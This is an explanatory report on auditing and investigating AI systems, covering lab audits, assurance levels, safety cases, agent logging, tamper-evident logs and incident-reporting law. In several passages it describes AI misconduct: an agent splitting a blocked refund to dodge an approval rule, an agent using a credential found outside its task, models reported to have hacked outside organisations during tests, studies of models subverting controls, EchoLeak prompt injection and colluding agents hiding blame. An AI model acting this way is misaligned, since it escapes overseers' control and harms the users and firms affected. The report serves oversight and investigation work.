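In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. They have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require certain redactions.

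OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited chains of thought, and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

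| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A separate scope for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's September commitment | Fixed pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | None to METR | None to METR or Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, without a veto | Assessors publish; Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
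| Redaction | Anthropic can require certain redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

Whoever sets an audit's scope can decide its result without changing the report. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, and METR sets its own priorities within it, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

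Apollo Research was supposed to have the broadest brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, from training through to internal use. Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over the scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", and OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), outside researchers warn that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A written scope listing the models, training stages and records would have made this dispute much easier to judge.

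Redactions can leave readers with conclusions they cannot check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

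Apollo Research may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. It is harder to defend the term that lets Apollo publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees can be wrong, but the rule lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of the remarks an investigator would most want to follow up. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which reduces this problem a little.

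These terms are still better than those OpenAI published in 2025, which required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. Anthropic's terms for METR are even better, provided Anthropic keeps its redactions narrow. Others should copy the provision in Transluce's agreement that sends the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. After an incident, an investigator would then know that a complete version existed and who had it.

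### Levels of assurance

Readers of audit reports need to be able to tell a three-week test from a multi-year inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose and give rough cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Output tests, a few internal documents, the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
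| 2, moderate | Months | Repeats of the company's own tests, samples of logs, staff interviews, some access to internals | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

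A typical conclusion at level 1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The researchers recommend level 1 for advanced developers in general and recommend that the leading ones move to level 2 fairly soon. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay for the audit.

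Several of the people who wrote the scale work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so auditors have helped to write the standard for audits. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance firm and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. These interests don't make the scale wrong, and its great strength is that it lists what an audit at each level would miss. On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic seems close to level 2 for the one risk it examined, and most of the OpenAI pilots look narrower.

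Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse once those conditions are no longer met. For instance, an audit opinion on an agent might lapse when the developer changes the model or gives the agent a new tool, which could happen within days.

PocketOS was never going to commission such an audit, because even the lowest level costs $300,000. Small deployers, and anyone who investigates them later, have to rely on documents.

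### The file an investigator would want

After a harm, an investigator would hope to find six things already written down:

- which model the system used and what data its developer trained it on
- the test results
- the known limits
- what the system had permission to do
- which people were supposed to oversee it
- the dates and contents of all changes

Several kinds of document cover parts of this list, and none covers all of it.

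The model card is the most familiar of these documents. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, several of them at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short public document describing a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, and its limits. Large developers now publish much longer versions, often called system cards. A card is a good place to check whether the developer had warned of a problem. But the developer chooses what to include, and Casper and colleagues note that a card is less informative than the full records of training and testing.

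Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must include in its technical documentation. This includes the system's version and purpose, its design choices, where its data came from and how people labelled it, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight measures, and changes made over the system's lifetime. The person responsible for each test report must sign and date it, so an investigator will know whom to question. The provider must prepare the documentation before putting the system on the market, and authorities can demand to see it.

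The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, regardless of when any harm occurs. If a bank buys a scoring model launched in January 2028 and nobody substantially modifies it, the provider may discard the file in January 2038 even if the bank is still using the model. For the listed high-risk uses, the duty now starts only in December 2027. An injured person has no general right under the Act to see the file.

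US regulation of medical devices handles change better. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release a new version under the plan only if it finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set. An investigator can later compare the release with a standard the maker set before it knew the result, which makes a substandard release much harder to excuse. However, the plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, and the test results are in the maker's own records.

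A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI now writes safety cases for its models, and Transluce will be able to review some of the documentation. The claims that Apollo Research set out to test show how such an argument fits together:

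1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its controls.
2. Demanding tests did not provoke subversion.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model had reasoned about subversion, someone could have detected it.

Claims 2 and 3 depend heavily on claim 4, because seeing no subversion is weak evidence if the model could hide it. A list of test scores would not show that dependence. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning. This finding therefore weakens three of the four claims, even if every test result stays the same.

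A company may write a safety case, the argument that a system is safe, to reach a conclusion it has already chosen. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A safety case is most useful when someone with no stake in the conclusion looks for flaws in it.

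### Files that describe the wrong system

Technical documentation that was accurate when written may describe a system that has since changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so excessively that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later explained that the results of its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

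The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the episode. But someone who received dangerous encouragement on 26 April had used a different version from someone who asked the same question on 24 April, and an investigator who repeated the conversation in May would have tested the wrong one. OpenAI promised afterwards to announce even subtle updates. Business customers can often choose a dated version that stays fixed, but developers eventually retire those versions. An investigator therefore needs the exact version as well as the model's name, and preferably a copy kept by the developer. Auditors at level 2 of the proposed scale would compare the statistical patterns in a model's answers to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

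A file can also describe a model accurately but leave out details of its deployment. Even a perfect file on Claude would not have mentioned PocketOS's token. Annex IV has the same gap by design. The provider describes how people should be able to oversee the system, but only the deployer knows who is on duty. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not expressly require deployers to record their names.

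A deployer could remedy this with little effort by keeping a single page that lists the exact model version, the standing instructions, the tools, each credential and what it allows, the person who can stop the system, and the date of every change. A coding agent isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Annex IV wouldn't have required PocketOS or its suppliers to write such a page. But to fill in the line about credentials, someone at the company would have had to look up what that token could do.

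## What must a system record while it runs?

An investigator needs a log to find out what a system did, because technical documents describe only what it could do. The log has to be made while the system runs. Aircraft and cars have carried automatic recorders for decades, so the rules for those recorders are a useful place to start.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Large commercial aircraft in the US must carry two recorders, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a page by the NTSB, the safety board that investigates crashes there. One records radio traffic and cockpit sounds, including the pilots' voices. The other records readings such as altitude, airspeed and heading. It can hold 25 hours of data, covering between 18 and more than 1,000 kinds of reading, according to an archived NTSB page. Neither shows which instrument a pilot was looking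 at, because US rules do not require video in the cockpit.

Cockpit voice recorders used to need only two hours of capacity, and new sound overwrote the old. After a near miss at San Francisco in 2017, the aircraft kept flying, and the recording had been overwritten by the time investigators asked for it, according to AVweb's *NTSB Calls For 25-Hour CVR Duration*. Werfelman's *A Boost for CVRs* (2018) reports that the US safety board cited nearly three dozen events in which two hours had not been enough. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, raises the minimum to 25 hours for new aircraft. It covers airliners with 30 or more seats built since May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026).

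A car's event data recorder typically saves the car's speed, braking and accelerator position for the five seconds before a crash, along with whether the seat belts were fastened and the airbags fired. A December 2024 US rule extends this to 20 seconds in future models. The device has no microphone or camera, and it saves data only after a trigger, such as a sharp change of speed or an airbag firing. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger it, so a fatal collision can leave no record.

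The basic data also don't show whether a person or software was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, therefore requires a separate storage system. This records the software version and the times when the automation switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a serious fault. A note to the regulation suggests room for 2,500 time stamps, about six months of use. The system need not keep camera images, so an investigator can tell that software was driving when the car hit a cyclist, but not whether the software had detected the cyclist.

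### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its daily operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, such as credit scoring or triage tools, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

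Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the matching duty for deployers. Banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead. Like the other high-risk duties, these duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

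Six months is a short time to keep logs. If an employer's software rejects an applicant in January 2028, and she learns in August that it rejected nearly everyone of her age, the log may have been lawfully deleted. The technical file is kept far longer, but it won't contain her case. She could argue that a hiring system's purpose justifies a longer period, since discrimination often takes time to notice, but the Act doesn't specify one. The words "under their control" leave another gap, because an employer that rents its software over the internet may control hardly any of the logs, and the firm that made the underlying model may be neither provider nor deployer of the hiring system.

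*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even good logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which a list of system events may not record.

These duties will not reach most agents anyway. A shop's refund agent, for example, is not on the high-risk list.

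### What an agent's log needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) work back from the possible causes of an incident to the records that would distinguish them. A cause may be how developers built the agent, its circumstances (an ambiguous task, a faulty tool, a malicious web page), or an error it made in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To test for all of these, investigators need a log of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about its tools.

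They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Copilot may have misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults need different repairs. Public advisories described the flaw, but outsiders could not tell which fault had occurred without the text the model had processed at each stage.

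An invented case shows what each kind of record adds. A customer buys two lamps from an online shop at €60 each and sends one back. The shop's AI agent refunds €120. The shop requires an employee to approve any refund above €100.

| Record | Typical log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The product's name | The dated model version, its sampling settings, and the version of the agent software |
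| Context the model saw | The customer's messages | Those messages, the standing instructions and the returns policy, in the exact form the model received |
| Tool calls and results | "Refund €120: successful" | The query to the order system, its reply ("refundable: €120"), the refund command and the payment firm's reply |
| Permissions used | Nothing | Which credential the agent used, and its limit of €200 |
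| Human approval | Nothing | Employee 17 approved at 14:02, on a screen that gave the sum but not the number of lamps returned |
| Agent identity | The shop's general account | This agent, in this session, acting for the shop on this customer's request |

With the typical log, the shop can't tell whether the model miscalculated, the customer persuaded it to pay more, the policy was badly written or the order system supplied a wrong figure. It will probably blame the model. The full log shows that the order system returned the total for the whole order, the agent copied it, and the employee had no chance of noticing. The main faults are in the order system and the approval screen. The agent is not entirely blameless, since a more careful one would have noticed that €120 was the price of two lamps.

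A typical log also leaves some rules impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can decide. If a log has no field for approvals, the rule about refunds above €100 is undecidable for every refund it covers, even if the log has a million entries.

Logs also need to include failed attempts. Suppose the shop's software had blocked the €120 refund for lack of approval, and the agent had then sent two refunds of €60. A list of completed refunds would contain only two permitted payments. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an investigator couldn't tell that the agent had avoided the approval rule. Nian and colleagues find that existing tools seldom record retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate steps.

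The row on identity matters because agents often work under a person's login. If the refund agent had used employee 17's account, the log would have listed employee 17 as both issuing and approving the refund.

A log should include the model's reasoning text too, subject to the doubts about chain of thought as an explanation.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps. It can read files, send email and run commands. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the data it leaves behind. Gruber and Hilgert installed one version on a virtual Linux computer, carried out a series of actions, and copied the disk after each. They compared successive copies to see which files each action had changed. They also read the program's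 source code and checked the recovered data against what they had typed.

OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session, which contains the user's messages and every tool call with its arguments and result. Deleting a session only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so an investigator can still find it. Backup copies of the settings show roughly which configuration applied at a given time.

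OpenClaw does not store the context given to the model. The software assembles that context afresh from instructions, memory files and earlier conversation, any of which may have changed by the time an investigator arrives. The transcript can show changes the agent made to its memory files, but not changes the user made by hand. For some leading models, the transcript also contains only a summary of the reasoning, because the supplier encrypts the rest.

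The most useful record of which tools the model could choose from was in a separate set of runtime logs. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes any of these logs that are more than 24 hours old. An owner who restarts a misbehaving agent the next day may destroy evidence, much as evidence was lost when the San Francisco aircraft kept flying. Investigators should copy the disk before the agent is restarted.

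The study covered one version of one program on one operating system, and the researchers did not examine memory or network traffic. OpenClaw may also keep better records than average. The researchers compare their findings with those of an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents. That study recovered no structured record of tool calls, but it had not looked for such records as a category of evidence, so some of the difference may come from the method.

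### Why replay often fails

Even with a full log, an investigator who runs the agent again often won't see it make the same mistake. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could, and the agent's behaviour still varied between runs. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

One cause is random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random. Suppose the model would write the wrong sum, €120, in 30% of runs even if the order system had replied correctly. The chance that three replays all give the right sum is 0.7³, or about 34%, so a shop that reran the case three times could easily conclude, wrongly, that its agent could not make this error. It helps to record the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws.

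Rerunning a model on the same prompt doesn't always reproduce its output, even with random sampling switched off, because computers round their results. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A model's output depends on billions of such additions, and their order can vary with how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts then diverge. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling and got 80 different answers. It made the answers identical by rewriting parts of the software, which then ran more slowly.

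When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the agent software replaces older parts with a summary, so an investigator who feeds in the original conversation gives the model text it did not have when it acted. The developer may also have changed or retired the model. Outside systems change too. Once somebody repairs the order system, the same query returns €60 and the agent behaves correctly.

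*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system record the seed, the sampling settings, a fingerprint of the model version and every tool's reply. The design has not yet been tested in experiments. An investigator would replay the run using the recorded replies, with real effects disabled so that, for example, nobody receives a second refund. If the run could not be reproduced exactly, the investigator would replay it many times and report how often the outcome occurred, with a margin of error.

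In the lamp case, suppose 96 of 100 replays with the recorded reply produce a €120 refund, but only 3 of 100 do when the reply is corrected to €60. The bad reply then raises the estimated probability of a €120 refund by 0.96 − 0.03 = 0.93. That is strong evidence that the bad reply caused the refund, even though no replay matches the original word for word.

### Detecting a changed log

The party that keeps a log may have reasons to alter it. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, a log that accepts only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures that let outsiders verify the entries.

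A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry eᵢ and the previous fingerprint, joined end to end (the sign ‖):

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a simplified version. Each entry is an amount of money, and each fingerprint is the last three digits of 31 × (previous fingerprint) + (entry), starting from a fingerprint of 1. Somebody then changes the approval in entry 3 from €120 to €60.

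| Entry | Original sum | Original fingerprint | Altered sum | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer returns a lamp | 60 | 091 | 60 | 091 |
| 2. Order system replies | 120 | 941 | 120 | 941 |
| 3. Employee approves | 120 | 291 | **60** | **231** |
| 4. Agent sends refund | 120 | 141 | 120 | **281** |
| 5. Agent tells customer | 120 | 491 | 120 | **831** |

If the forger changes only the entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint, 291. If the forger replaces that fingerprint with 231, entry 4 no longer matches. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later fingerprint as well.

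The owner of the log can rebuild the chain this way in a fraction of a second, and the result is consistent. Signatures don't prevent this if the owner also holds the signing key. Protection requires keeping a copy of the last fingerprint somewhere the owner can't reach, such as with a customer, an insurer or a public register. Anyone who holds the number 491 can then prove that a log ending in 831 is not the original. The outside copy also exposes the simpler trick of cutting off the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

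A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Sardianos and colleagues suggest numbering the entries on each channel, so that a jump from 42 to 44 shows that an entry is missing. They also suggest placing recorders outside the agents' reach at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. An action through an unmonitored route would still leave no gap in the numbering.

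A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when written. If the agent logs "customer confirmed the amount" when the customer did not, the chain preserves the false entry. Recording the customer's message is safer than recording the agent's description of it.

An agent's record of its own actions is especially unreliable if outsiders can hijack the agent. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are a good reason to keep the recorder separate from the agent, although the scan did not measure the quality of logs.

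### When no firm holds the whole record

The lamp refund might involve three firms, each with its own agent. The courier's agent logs "parcel received for order 5512", the shop's agent logs "order 5512 returned", and the payment company's agent logs "shop authorised €120 for order 5512". The courier's and the payment company's logs are both accurate. The mistake happened in the hand-over from courier to shop, when the shop's agent logged a parcel for the order as the return of the order, and nobody can see that without comparing the courier's log with the shop's.

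Each firm has a contract with its neighbour at most, and may treat its log as confidential. The customer has none of the logs. Nian and colleagues note that runtime records usually show which agent carried out an action more reliably than they show the chain of requests that led to it.

They also tested a way to recover the missing links without logs. The method slightly changes each agent's choice of words, in a statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can look for these patterns in a finished text and work out which agent wrote which part. In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text, counted in word fragments, to the right agent. The passages it marked out overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%.

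Removing every agent identifier made the task much harder. Agent-level attribution accuracy was then only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for rival methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, though the rivals' low scores suggest that the measure is harder to satisfy than guessing one agent correctly. The method is far from reliable enough to serve as evidence in court. It also works only if the developers planted the patterns beforehand, and it attributes text, whereas the money was sent through a tool call. Nian and colleagues say that it can't establish whether an agent followed a rule and can't replace a good log.

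Several agents can also hide a cause from an investigator who has all the logs. Suppose either of two agents would have sent the wrong refund if the other had not. Remove one in a replay and the harm still happens, so neither appears to have caused it. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this "attribution laundering". Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when an investigator removes the agents in the set S, and let A be the set of all the agents. Their measure is

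ρ = [v(A) − Σ v({a})] / v(A)

where the sum runs over the single agents a. With two interchangeable agents, removing either has no effect and removing both prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. With two agents in sequence, both of them necessary, ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. A value near 1 directs the investigator to the combination and to whoever assembled it. But the calculation needs replays of every agent, and those are hardest to get when the agents belong to different firms.

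As a modest first step, every firm could pass along a common case number and log it with each request it receives or sends. If each firm also stored the latest fingerprints of its neighbours' logs, none could rewrite its own log without being noticed. The operator of the software that coordinates the agents is best placed to require this in its contracts.

### What good logs cost

Checking and recording tool calls need not slow a system much. Nian and colleagues describe a gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

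Storage is cheap as well, at least for text. If a shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and each produces 100 kilobytes of logs, six months of logs take up about 180 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Logs take up far more space if the agent works from screenshots, or if the software saves the whole context again at every step instead of saving each piece once.

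Privacy is a more serious concern, because a customer-service agent's full log contains people's addresses, complaints and sometimes illnesses. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend a standard period for keeping complete logs, an extension when an incident needs investigating, and longer periods from the start for agents that handle money or accounts.

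Aviation protects privacy by restricting who may hear a recording. US law, for instance, forbids the safety board to publish cockpit audio. Access to agent logs could be restricted in the same way, with full records for investigators and edited ones for everyone else. A firm can also delete the text of an entry after some months and keep its fingerprint. If a customer or another firm later produces a copy, the fingerprint shows whether it is genuine.

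Logs are also attractive to thieves, because a complete record of tool calls may include the passwords and tokens that authorised them. A log should therefore identify a credential without containing it. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and another agent could find one in a log that includes credentials.

Legal risk is the hardest drawback of logging to address, because a full log can prove a firm's negligence and the firm can avoid creating that evidence by keeping no logs. A cautious lawyer might well advise a short retention period, even though a court may later draw inferences from the missing records. Voluntary logging will therefore tend to be weakest at the firms with most to hide. Legislators should extend the logging duty to any agent that can move money, delete data or change someone's account, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk.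 They should also forbid deletion once a firm knows of a serious incident.

Sardianos and colleagues also propose that, before an agent starts work, its deployer sign and publish a statement of which records it will keep and for how long. An investigator who later found no approval records could then tell whether the deployer had never promised to keep them or had promised and lost them.

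## Who must be told after an incident, and who may investigate?

A log helps an outside investigator only if someone outside the firm learns about the incident. The public heard about the PocketOS deletion because the company's founder chose to post about it. Firms must report some car crashes, some medical injuries and a few dangers from the largest AI models, but the rules differ in what triggers a report, how quickly it is due and whether anyone else can read it.

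### Reporting duties in force

| Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers and operators of automated vehicles (US) | A crash within 30 seconds of the system being in use that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag; for fully automated vehicles, also a tow-away | 5 days; lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles by the 15th of the next month | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Yes, with some details withheld |
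| Makers of medical devices (US) | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the maker must act urgently to protect the public | FDA | Yes, without patients' names |
| Hospitals using devices (US) | A death or serious injury | 10 working days | The maker; for deaths, the FDA too | Only reports that reach the FDA |
| Makers of medical devices (EU) | An event that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority | Generally not |
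| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models (EU) | Disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office | No |
| Developers of frontier models (California, SB 53) | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another suitable authority | No, but yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |

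The crash-reporting order for automated vehicles is the most useful to outsiders and the one that regulators have loosened. Companies once had one day to report the worst crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the extension of the initial deadline to five days. According to a Federal Register notice, a report needs only enough basic information for the regulator to identify crashes worth following up. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarises the current reporting triggers.

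The published data lack some of the details an investigator would most want. According to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), an earlier version of the order let companies keep confidential the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA also says companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as full automation, or the reverse.

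The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't set a deadline in days. Those deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that hasn't signed the code still has to report, but can argue about what counts as undue delay.

Article 73 of the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened within 15 days, or 10 if someone died, or 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure. Like Article 86, it has formally applied since August 2026, but providers will have little to report under it until the high-risk rules start. It also forbids providers to alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes until they have told the authorities,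 and this rule is worth copying elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the event, or of its product's part in it, so a firm that monitors its systems badly gets more time. When OpenAI's models hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that they were responsible, and even a five-day deadline would not have started until then.

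### One injury and its deadlines

Imagine a hospital in Ohio that uses a medical device to suggest insulin doses. The device's maker built it on a general-purpose model from a large Californian developer. On Monday 2 November 2026 the device suggests 40 units instead of 4. A nurse gives the dose, and the patient suffers lasting brain damage.

The hospital has ten working days to tell the maker, which means by 17 November because of a public holiday. If the hospital waits until then, the maker has until 17 December to tell the FDA, unless it realises sooner that it must act urgently to protect other patients. The developer of the model has no deadline, because the FDA's rules apply to the device's maker and SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. That law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single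 incident. It also covers an injury caused by loss of control over a model, but a badly calculated dose would hardly count as that.

If the hospital were in Lyon and told the maker the same day, the maker would have until 12 November to report to the French authority, because the brain damage is an unanticipated serious decline in health. Article 73 would add nothing even if it were fully in operation, because for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves physical injuries to the device rules. The developer would have 15 days to report after learning of its model's involvement, if the model is capable enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules and the developer has signed the code. But the developer may learn of the involvement only if the maker tells it, which could be months later.

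A small change in the facts can remove the reporting duty. If the patient had got the same wrong dose from an ordinary chatbot at home in Ohio, none of the American duties in the table would apply. If the nurse had noticed the mistake in time, the hospital would not have had to report it, although the maker might have had to report a malfunction once it learned of one. None of these rules would cover the PocketOS deletion either, because nobody was hurt and Railway recovered the data.

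Nor do any of the rules in the table require anyone to tell the patient that an AI system suggested the dose.

### What the authorities can do with a report

NHTSA can demand documents and order recalls, and the FDA can inspect a device maker's premises and records. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive reports and pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer. The state's attorney general can seek fines.

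The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to request documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model's sale. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations during tests, the Commission's AI Office used the mildest of these powers and asked both companies for information. It did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

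The Commission had still gone no further by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson said it was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

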